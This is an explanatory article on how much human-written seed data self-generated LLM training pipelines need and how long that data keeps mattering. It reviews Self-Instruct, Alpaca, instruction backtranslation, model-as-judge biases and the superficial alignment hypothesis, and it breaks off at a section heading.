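# Human seed data in self-generated training: how much is needed and how long it matters

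## What seed data is and how self-generated training uses it

Seed data is the human-made material from which a language model starts producing its own training data. It can be tasks, answers to those tasks, or rankings of answers by quality. The model turns a few hundred or a few thousand of these human examples into a much larger training set. How few examples are enough is a separate question from how long they keep shaping a model that trains on its own output, and a pipeline can do well on the first without anyone having checked the second.

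### From predicting text to following instructions

Training starts from a base model, a language model that its developers have trained only to predict text. A base model makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect demonstrations, each an instruction paired with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce the answers. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), training pushes down the quantity

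$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^t \mid x, y^{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y^{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is low when the model gives each next token of the human answer a high probability. SFT has a weak spot, which Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, points out: it only ever shows the model good answers, so nothing in it marks an answer as worse.

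Preference pairs fill that gap. A preference pair is one instruction with a better and a worse answer. The older way of using such pairs is to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer people will like, and then to apply reinforcement learning so that the language model scores well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Its loss is

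$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \big[ \log \sigma ( \beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l ) \big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure how far training has shifted the probabilities of the better (winning) and worse (losing) answers in a pair. For an answer $y$ to an instruction $x$, the ratio is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the answer's probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$, commonly 0.1, sets how tightly training ties the model to the reference.

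At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term in the round brackets becomes 0.139 and the loss drops to 0.626. The loss would drop by the same amount if the better answer's probability stayed the same and the worse one's fell to a quarter of its starting value, because the DPO loss depends only on how much the better answer's probability has risen relative to the worse one's. The formula doesn't include where the answers came from, so people may have written both, one, or neither.

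The answers still have to be judged, and a model can do that too. In this setup, called model as judge, a language model is prompted to compare two answers or score a single one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Using a model as the judge made judging cheap enough to include in a training loop.

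### The loop

Most self-generating pipelines are variations on the same sequence:

1. People write the seed.
2. Developers fine-tune a base model on it and get the first model of the series. (Some pipelines skip this and only put seed examples into a prompt.)
3. The current model generates new instructions, new answers, or both.
4. A filter throws part of this away. It may be a crude rule, such as dropping near-duplicates, or a model as judge that scores every answer.
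5. Developers train the next model on what is left, and return to step 3 with it.

One pass through steps 3 to 5 is a round.

Training a model on its own outputs predates chatbots. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count self-training among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. A classifier first learns from a small human-labelled set. It then predicts labels for unlabelled examples, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and retrains on those together with the human labels. The selection is essential because, as Amini and colleagues note, a classifier that labelled everything at once would perform the same after retraining. Wrong labels that pass the selection become training data for the next round, and the errors can compound.

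The other precursor of self-generated training is back-translation. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used it to improve an English-to-German system. They machine-translated human-written German sentences into English, then trained the system on these pairs mixed with ordinary human translations. The English was flawed, but the system was learning to produce the German, which was human text. Scores rose by 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human reference translation. The human-translated data was far more than a seed, though, with 4.2 million pairs against 3.6 million half-synthetic ones.

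### Four jobs for one seed example

In an invented seed item, the instruction is "My bread came out flat and dense. What should I change?" One volunteer answers that the yeast may be dead, explains how to test it in warm water, and advises letting the dough double in size before baking. Another writes "Try a different recipe." Other people rank the yeast answer first.

The item can serve as an example in a prompt. The pipeline gives a model the bread question and a few others, with an instruction to write another like them. The model might write, "The leaves on my tomato plants are turning yellow. What am I doing wrong?" The model doesn't have to train on the bread question itself. Self-Instruct uses its 175 human-written tasks this way.

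In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a question about yeast and its answer can serve as a training demonstration. Instruction backtranslation starts from 3,200 demonstrations and also trains a model on such pairs in reverse, to produce the question from the answer. That model can then take a passage about yeast from a website and generate an instruction that the passage would answer well.

Training a model to judge answers also requires the lazy answer. Each training input contains the question, one of the two answers and a request to grade it. The target output is a high grade for the yeast advice and a low grade for "Try a different recipe." Self-rewarding models learn to judge from human rankings, then grade their own answers.

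The human-written yeast answer can also be a target for the model to match, as in self-play fine-tuning. In each round, the current model writes its own answer to the bread question, and training uses the two answers as a preference pair, with the human answer preferred. Once the two answers look alike, the model can learn nothing more from the pair.

The number of seed examples doesn't show how much human work went into them. One example may be a one-line question, a careful answer that took half an hour, or several answers plus the votes of everyone who ranked them.

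### One-time and re-used seeds

A one-time seed trains only the first model of the series, while a re-used seed enters generation or training again in every round. If the seed for the bread item was one-time, then by round three the yeast answer's effect on the model's parameters has to survive further training on other text. If the seed is re-used, the yeast answer is still in the data. How long a seed matters therefore depends on how its effect fades if it is one-time, and on how much it still contributes as generated text accumulates if it is re-used.

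Amini and colleagues give a self-training loss that averages the losses on human-labelled and machine-labelled examples separately, then adds the two averages with a fixed weight. The human examples therefore keep the same total weight however many machine-labelled examples are added. In a pipeline that pools all examples, a thousand human examples shrink from half the data to 1% as the number of generated examples grows from a thousand to 99,000.

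*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) re-uses its seed by putting it back into the training data in each round. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) re-uses only the instructions from its seed. A base model, M0, becomes M1 through SFT on the seed. M2 and M3 then come from DPO on pairs whose answers and scores the preceding model produced. The human-written answers are therefore used once, but the human-written instructions return as six of the eight examples in the prompt whenever the pipeline needs new instructions.

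### Why builders want the seed small

The obvious reason to limit human data is its cost. To build a benchmark of model judges in *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators $25 an hour on average, and each comparison of two answers took about 12 minutes. At about $5 per comparison, a million would cost $5 million, and some chat models have used more than a million human annotations. These annotators also wrote out reasons on five criteria, so a simple vote would cost less. Demonstrations tend to be even harder to collect. Rafailov and colleagues note that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one.

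The other reason is more speculative. Yuan and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by the level of human performance, so superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. They may be right, but they test their model's judging by how well it agrees with human rankings, and this test can't show whether the model judges better than people.

An objection to both reasons is that the generated data may lack variety. According to Jiang, methods that expand a small seed often inherit its narrowness. A model that has seen 175 kinds of task may keep inventing variations on those. How serious this is depends on how much variety the base model already has, which is an empirical question.

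### The Open Assistant dataset

Instruction backtranslation and self-rewarding models both take their seed data from a public collection of conversation trees, which Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers built the collection. In each tree, one volunteer writes an opening prompt, others write alternative replies as the assistant, and others continue from any of those replies. Any path down from the opening prompt is a conversation. Volunteers rank the assistant replies when a prompt has several, and the project merges conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting procedure that settles the clearest head-to-head majorities first. The best reply gets rank 0. Both pipelines take their demonstrations from rank-0 English replies to opening prompts, and the self-rewarding pipeline also uses the rankings.

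The collection holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but only 10,968 of its 66,497 conversation trees are complete, and 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. The data is also not purely human, since 8,576 messages are synthetic and Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools.

Open Assistant may also reflect the tastes of a narrow group. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of heavy users wrote a large part of the text, and the guidelines asked for replies that were polite, helpful, concise and friendly. The rankings are also limited because they compare answers written by people. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly why reinforcement learning on those rankings brought them smaller gains than other groups had reported from rankings of model-written answers. A model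 that learns to judge from Open Assistant faces the same mismatch when it starts grading its own output, since it learned from comparisons of human-written answers.

### How these studies keep score

AlpacaEval is one of two benchmarks that come up repeatedly. It gives the same 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline model. A judge built on GPT-4 estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these estimates is the win rate. The baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 2023 and later the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so win rates from the two versions cannot be compared.

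MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. GPT-4 usually grades the answers on a scale up to 10.

Both depend on a model judge, and model judges tend to favor long answers. Zheng and colleagues showed this by padding 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%. But length also affects GPT-4's verdicts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) took the baseline model, which by definition scores 50% against its own answers, and told it to be brief or to be detailed. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Their corrected version fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the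 difficulty of the instruction, then recomputes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. With this correction, the same prompts move the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agrees more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

Newer judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. On pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models leaned towards the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter. Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with human votes on ordinary answers, and ten of the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier.

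In self-generated training, a model that grades its own answers and favours longer ones will train itself to write longer answers, and a GPT-4 judge with the same bias will then score the change as an improvement. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges tended to favour answers from their own model family, and when a model grades itself, every answer comes from that family.

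## Self-Instruct and its 175 written tasks

Self-Instruct was an attempt to teach a base model to follow instructions with almost no human labelling. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, started from 175 human-written tasks, had GPT-3 invent more than 52,000 others, and then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on what it had written. They used the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters. (The matching number is a coincidence.)

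The authors and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the seed tasks without drawing on existing datasets. Each task consists of an instruction and one instance, which has an output and, where needed, an input. One task is to list the four smallest perfect numbers, and its output is "6, 28, 496, and 8128". Others are to suggest a high-protein breakfast without eggs, politely decline an invitation, or write the opening scene of a horror film. Of the 175 tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the answer must come from a short list of labels.

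Wang and colleagues expected a varied seed to help. They argue that GPT-3 is more likely to generate coding tasks if its prompt contains some, and that including code in the example answers helps it write code of its own. This is plausible, but they didn't run the pipeline with a narrower seed to check.

### From eight examples to a finished task

The task pool starts as the 175 seeds. For each request, the pipeline draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list up to Task 15 at most. A base model can do this without extra training because continuing a list is ordinary text prediction. At this stage the prompt includes no inputs or outputs for the instructions.

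GPT-3 then sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and other tasks. Each prompt contains 31 labeled seed instructions, 12 for classification tasks and 19 for other tasks, followed by the new instruction.

The sorting matters because GPT-3 writes instances for the two groups differently. For ordinary tasks, it first makes up an input and then answers it. For example, given a generated instruction to find the length of a word and its number of vowels, GPT-3 supplied the word "hello" and the output "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". If an instruction needs no input, GPT-3 writes only the output.

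Having GPT-3 write the input before the output produced unbalanced data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so nearly all the examples would have had the same label. For classification tasks, the pipeline therefore has GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one.

The prompts for writing instances contain a fixed set of seed tasks, this time with their answers. One task is to list all the country names in a paragraph about the James Bond novel *Dr. No*, and the human-written answer wrongly includes "English", "German" and "Chinese". GPT-3 had that mistake in its prompt while writing answers for some 40,000 tasks. It probably did little harm, but with a seed this small, one careless answer is repeated in many prompts.

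### Filtering out near-copies

A new instruction enters the pool only if its overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. The measure of overlap is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have $m$ and $n$ words and the shared sequence has $L$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 generates "Write a short poem about the moon". Both have seven words and they share six, so the score is $12/14$, about 0.86, and the pipeline rejects the new instruction.

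That result seems sensible, but the filter compares only wording, not meaning. "Compose a few lines of verse on the ocean" is the same task as the poem about the sea, but the two share only "a" and "the", so the new version scores 0.25 and passes easily. "Translate the following sentence into Welsh" would block "Translate the following sentence into Korean", which scores 0.83, although the two require quite different knowledge.

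The remaining filters are cruder. The pipeline drops instructions containing words such as "images" or "graphs", since GPT-3 could only handle text. It also drops duplicate instances and instances with the same input but different outputs, but no filter checks whether an answer is right.

### A small share of the pool, most of every prompt

The final pool held 52,445 generated instructions, so the 175 human-written tasks made up about 0.3% of it. But human-written tasks still made up 75% of the examples in every prompt that asked for new tasks, because each prompt used six human-written instructions and two generated ones, even as the pool grew.

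The pipeline reuses its seed instructions heavily. Each prompt yields at most seven new instructions, so GPT-3 needed at least roughly 7,500 prompts, and each seed instruction must have appeared in more than 250 of them on average. Near the end of the run, a given seed instruction was about 900 times as likely to appear in a prompt as a given generated one.

Wang and colleagues included the two generated examples to promote diversity. They don't compare other mixes, so it is unclear whether six human-written examples and two generated ones work better than eight human-written ones. The ratio is still the default in the data-generation tools of CAMEL-AI, an open-source software library, and researchers also adopted it for self-rewarding models.

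The seed tasks also went into the training data. The code and data release for *Self-Instruct* (2022) includes a fine-tuning file with the 175 seeds alongside the generated instances. The seeds make up only about 0.2% of that file, so any large influence they have on the finished model most likely comes through the prompts.

GPT-3 doesn't change while the pool grows, and it is trained only once, at the end. So although the pipeline constantly reuses its seed tasks, it provides no evidence on how long their influence lasts over several rounds of training.

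### Nearly half the data has something wrong with it

The 52,445 instructions came with 82,439 instances. Most were short, with an average output of 19 words. To check their quality, one of the authors went through 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each:

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
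| Is everything valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was evidently much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. For example, given "What is your salary?", it produced a fragment of Python code, and when asked to find which of six people had the highest salary, it answered "Highest salary". Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples have the right format or are partly correct, and they think such examples can still be useful for training.

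The evidence on variety is harder to interpret. More than half of the generated instructions have a ROUGE-L overlap below 0.3 with even the closest seed, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-3 went well beyond its examples. It may have, but the line of verse about the ocean would also count as new by that standard, at 0.25, so a low overlap can't rule out that GPT-3 was partly rewording the seed. The 20 most common verbs, with four objects each, covered only 14% of the instructions. This is somewhat better evidence of variety, though about half of the instructions were too complex for the analysis or were phrased as questions.

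### How the fine-tuned model did

Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on it cost another $338. Wang and colleagues first tested the fine-tuned model on 119 tasks it had not trained on from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks from academic research. They scored each answer by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. Plain GPT-3 scored 6.8 and the fine-tuned model scored 39.9. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

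The 33-point jump probably overstates how much better GPT-3 became at the tasks. Plain GPT-3 tended to repeat itself and run on past the answer, and ROUGE-L penalises surplus text even when the output contains the right answer. T5-LM, another model without instruction training and about a sixteenth of the size, scored 25.7. Learning to answer briefly and stop could account for a good part of the gain.

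Human-made data helped most when it resembled the benchmark. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from the benchmark's own human-made training set, and it scored 49.5, well above the self-instructed model. Some of that lead comes from familiarity with the benchmark's style. Adding the self-generated data raised the score to 51.6. When GPT-3 was trained instead on 50,000 examples from the human-made collection behind a model called T0, it scored only 37.9, slightly below the self-instructed model.

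Academic tasks are a poor guide to what users want, so some of the authors wrote 252 more instructions on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of them then graded the models' answers from A to D without knowing which model had written each one. If grades A and B count as acceptable, the self-instructed GPT-3 gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001, but far more often than GPT-3 trained on either human-made collection. The two graders agreed well on which answers were acceptable (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75).

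One research group had thus written the seed and the test and done the grading. Blind grading deals with favouritism, but it can't help if the test resembles the seed because similar people wrote both. There is a hint of this in the average overlap between a seed instruction and its closest match in the test, which was 0.34, compared with 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. Both figures are low, though, and only one instruction, "answer the following question", appears word for word in both the seed and the 252 test tasks, with different questions after it.

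The 252 tasks have since become part of AlpacaEval, a much more widely used test. They make up almost a third of it, according to *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023).

To explain why a model improves by training on its own half-faulty answers, Wang and colleagues conjecture that a large base model is already quite familiar with instructions from its pretraining text, and that human examples only adjust it lightly. If so, a small seed could be enough, because the model needs to learn little from it. They acknowledge that, for the same reason, the gains may go mainly to tasks that are common in the pretraining text, leaving the model brittle on unusual ones. They also expect the method to work best for larger models.

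### More tasks or better answers

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on smaller samples of the generated data and graded each version on the 252 tasks. The grades improved with more data but levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the full set. In a separate run, the researchers kept all the instructions and inputs but had a stronger model rewrite the outputs. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better, so by that stage it needed better answers more than it needed additional tasks.

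The smallest data size in the plot of these results, 175, represents GPT-3 trained on the seed tasks alone, not a small run of Self-Instruct. It is a baseline for measuring the value of generated data, and the larger samples did improve on it. But all of those samples come from a pool that GPT-3 generated from the full 175 seeds. Wang and colleagues never varied the number of seeds, so their results don't show whether 50 would have done as well, or 1,000 better. Later experiments have used fewer seeds, and some have used none.

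### Alpaca

Three months after Self-Instruct, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, popularized the method. It used the same 175 seed tasks but generated its data with text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model that already followed instructions. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, on these examples cost under $100.

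They also simplified the pipeline. Their published script, *generate_instruction.py*, puts three complete human-written seed tasks into each prompt and never uses generated tasks as examples. The model writes instructions, inputs and outputs together in large batches. The ROUGE-L threshold is still 0.7. The script also discards every instruction that begins with "Write a program", because the model kept adding those words to existing instructions.

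Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on the Self-Instruct test tasks, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it decades earlier.

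Wang's 2025 dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, describes Self-Instruct as a demonstration of model self-improvement. That fits the original experiment, where GPT-3 wrote the data and was then trained on it, but it doesn't fit Alpaca, where LLaMA was trained on a better model's output (distillation). The 175 seed tasks were only a small part of the help LLaMA got.

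### One seed, three very different results

Wang, who led the work on Self-Instruct, was also first author of a study that shows how much the writer of the data matters. Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets and ran the same tests on each version. Three of the datasets derive from Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks. The table gives those three models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and their AlpacaEval win rates against text-davinci-003.

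| Training data | Model that wrote the tasks | Model that wrote the answers | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | – |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 63.1% |

Here, training on the Self-Instruct data pushed LLaMA below its untuned level on MMLU and on all four of the other benchmarks, which covered maths, general reasoning, questions in several languages, and coding. The coding score fell from 28.6 to 12.5. This doesn't contradict the original results, since plain GPT-3 could barely follow instructions and LLaMA was trained on another model's output, including its mistakes. But it suggests that the gains in the original study depended a good deal on how poorly GPT-3 followed instructions to begin with.

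The win rates need some caution because GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4's answers in the third dataset were on average more than five times as long as those in the Self-Instruct data, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that win rates closely tracked the number of different tokens a model produced. MMLU doesn't reward long answers, and on that test GPT4-Alpaca was less than two points ahead of Alpaca. The gap between Self-Instruct and Alpaca appears on both measures. The 90–89 result probably overstated Alpaca's quality, because it is hard to reconcile with Alpaca's 21.9% against the same opponent, even allowing for a different judge and a broader set of instructions.

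For comparison, LLaMA trained on Open Assistant's human-written conversations had a win rate of 58.1%. Training on data generated from the 175 seed tasks could lead to a win rate far below that or slightly above it, depending on which model generated the data.

Researchers have kept using the same tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025), which adds reinforcement learning to the Self-Instruct recipe, starts from them with two sizes of Llama 2 and with Mistral 7B. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days. Reusing the tasks makes the pipelines easier to compare, but it also means that Self-Instruct, Alpaca and *REFINE-AF* are not independent evidence that 175 examples are enough, since a different set of 175 might work better or worse.

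## Instruction backtranslation and its 3,200 demonstrations

Self-Instruct's weak point was its answers, which GPT-3 wrote. Instruction backtranslation takes its answers from web pages that people wrote. As in back-translation between languages, a model generates only the inputs, which here are the instructions.

Li and colleagues started from their 3,200 Open Assistant demonstrations and Meta's LLaMA base models with 7, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and named the resulting models Humpback.

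### One web passage from start to finish

Li and colleagues sampled 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each passage is the text under a heading. For example, a gardening page might have a section headed "Storing dahlias" that explains how to lift, dry and pack the tubers. The pipeline extracts that explanation. It keeps sections of 600 to 3,000 characters and drops those with repetitive sentences or headings such as "advertisement".

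The backward model, the copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on the seed to predict instructions from responses, then writes the missing instruction. For the dahlia passage, it might write "How do I keep dahlia tubers alive over the winter?" In a real case, it wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era" for a text about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts.

Many of these pairs are poor, so a forward model grades them. The first grader is the seed model, another copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on the same 3,200 demonstrations to produce answers from instructions. Its prompt contains the instruction, the passage and a scale from 1 to 5, and asks for a brief reason before the score. Off-topic or promotional text gets a 1, a helpful answer that reads like a blog post gets a 3, and an answer that looks as if an expert assistant wrote it for this instruction gets a 5. If the seed model wrongly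 scores the dahlia passage as a chatty blog post and gives it a 3, the pair is rejected because the cutoff is 4.5.

The pairs that pass join the 3,200 demonstrations as training data for an intermediate model, which again starts from plain LLaMA. This model regrades all the pairs, and this time the dahlia pair gets a 5. The pair enters the final model's training set with the backward model's original instruction and the answer in the gardener's own words. In this second round, 41,821 pairs passed, about 8% of the candidates. A cutoff of 4 would have admitted 195,043. The final training set also includes the 3,200 demonstrations, which make up about 7% of it.

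Every training example also carries a tag. Seed demonstrations come with the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant", and web pairs with "Answer with knowledge from web search". The finished model's prompt includes both tags.

The seed doesn't have to cover a topic such as dahlias, because the facts come from the corpus. The 3,200 demonstrations show the backward model what requests look like and the forward model what an assistant's answer looks like. They affect the selection standard less directly. Training on them makes the base model able to follow a grading prompt, even if none of them is an example of grading, and Li and colleagues wrote the scale in that prompt themselves.

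### A poor judge that still helps

To measure how well a model selects good pairs, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% good. Precision is the share of a model's picks that are good, and recall is the share of the good pairs that it picks.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Intermediate model | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

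The seed model found only four or five of the roughly 50 good pairs. The intermediate model found about 22, but also picked about 20 poor ones. Both models had higher precision than random picking, which would give 0.20, but were far behind GPT-4. The second round mostly improved recall, which matters in a large pool because it determines how much usable text the pipeline discards.

Li and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 100 pairs from each grader's selection. The win rates were 35.7%, 37.7% and 41.0%, in the order of the table. The standard errors are about 3 points, so the difference in win rate between the seed model's selection and the intermediate model's could be noise. They conclude that even imprecise selection improves instruction following.

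### How Humpback compares

The win rates below are AlpacaEval scores against text-davinci-003. Guanaco is a LLaMA model trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, and LIMA is one trained on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations.

| Model | Human-annotated examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback 65B | 3,200 | 83.71% |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.80% |
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70% |
| Humpback 70B (from Llama 2) | 3,200 | 87.94% |
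| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million | 92.66% |

Humpback 70B comes within five points of Meta's own chat model with less than a four-hundredth of the annotations. Guanaco is a closer comparison because both it and Humpback learned from Open Assistant, though Guanaco's examples also include later turns of the conversations, which may matter a lot. In *REInstruct*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024) list the 7B Guanaco at 46.58%, and they got 61.70% by training LLaMA 7B on only 3,000 top-ranked replies to opening prompts. Part of Humpback's lead over Guanaco therefore probably comes from a better choice of demonstrations rather than the web text.

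Answer length may also have affected the win rates, which don't include the length correction introduced later. The selected web answers average 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the seed answers. Human raters also preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco and text-davinci-003, on up to 1,130 prompts. However, Li and colleagues had picked the 29 raters from 1,000 applicants partly because they agreed with the researchers' preferences on a screening test.

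How much knowledge the model absorbed from the corpus is less clear. Training raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 54.8 to 59.0 with no examples in the prompt. But plain LLaMA scored 63.4 with five worked examples in its prompt, so the gain may largely come from the model getting used to being asked questions.

### The seed and the web text need each other

Li and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of the pipeline at a time, by training the 7B model on different data mixtures. Unselected web pairs didn't help in any quantity, and adding more sometimes made the model worse. Adding more selected pairs improved the model, but selected pairs alone didn't beat the seed data alone. Training on selected pairs and seed data together beat training on either one by a wide margin.

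The researchers' explanation is that the seed has the style people want from an assistant and the web text adds variety. The gains fit this account. On 41 of 251 test prompts, text-davinci-003 beat the seed model but lost to Humpback. Of those 41, 30 asked for information or advice and only three involved reasoning. One example that the researchers present as an improvement in mathematics is still wrong. It asks for the average speed of a runner who covers two three-mile laps in 45 minutes. The seed model answered 4 miles per hour and the improved model answered 13.33, but the right answer is 8.

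This is evidence that human seed demonstrations still contribute when generated pairs outnumber them 13 to 1. However, it covers only two rounds, and the training data included the demonstrations in both.

Tagging the two sources separately also seems to help. The model's win rate was 66.47% with the tags and 59.96% without them in training or testing. A model trained with tags but given only the seed's tag at test time scored 62.69%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the benefit is likely but not certain. On 30 sensitive prompts, Li and colleagues found that using the seed's tag alone tended to produce safer answers, so the model could still distinguish the assistant's style from the web's.

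### Whether a few thousand examples are enough

LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few thousand good demonstrations should be enough. Li and colleagues reply that more data still helps if its quality is high. Neither their 7B nor their 65B model had stopped improving at 40,000 selected pairs.

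They measured the effect by fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ of models trained on $N$ examples:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how many points each doubling of the data adds, and $C$ is a constant. All the models in this comparison started from LLaMA 7B.

| Training data | Source of the answers | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Open Assistant and selected web text | 6.95 |
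| WizardLLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Web forums and hired or expert writers | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Academic language tasks | 0.22 |

Doubling Humpback's data therefore added about three and a half times as much as doubling Alpaca's. Humpback's data wasn't necessarily better at every size, because $\alpha$ measures the slope and not the starting level. Models were also trained for longer on larger datasets, from 30 steps for 100 examples to 1,600 steps for 51,200. The schedule was the same for every data source, so the ranking stands, but some of the apparent benefit of more data could come from longer training.

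Whether the reply refutes the hypothesis depends on what a model learns from the extra examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tracked different kinds of mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. About 100 examples fixed most errors of style and format, while reasoning kept improving with more data. If chat training works the same way, 3,200 demonstrations are more than enough to teach a model the style of an assistant, and further gains come from something other than style.

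Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think that both sides have argued over a claim too vague to test. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score with access to the model. A program that fine-tunes the model has to include its training data, so demonstrations count towards the length. Under the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Steady gains from more data are consistent with this, because a higher target score can require a longer program. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the target score. In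 their experiments, base models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before performance levelled off. Humpback's seed is about 4 megabytes of uncompressed text and its selected web pairs about 74, although the models and tests are too different for a close comparison.

### When the model is too small to choose

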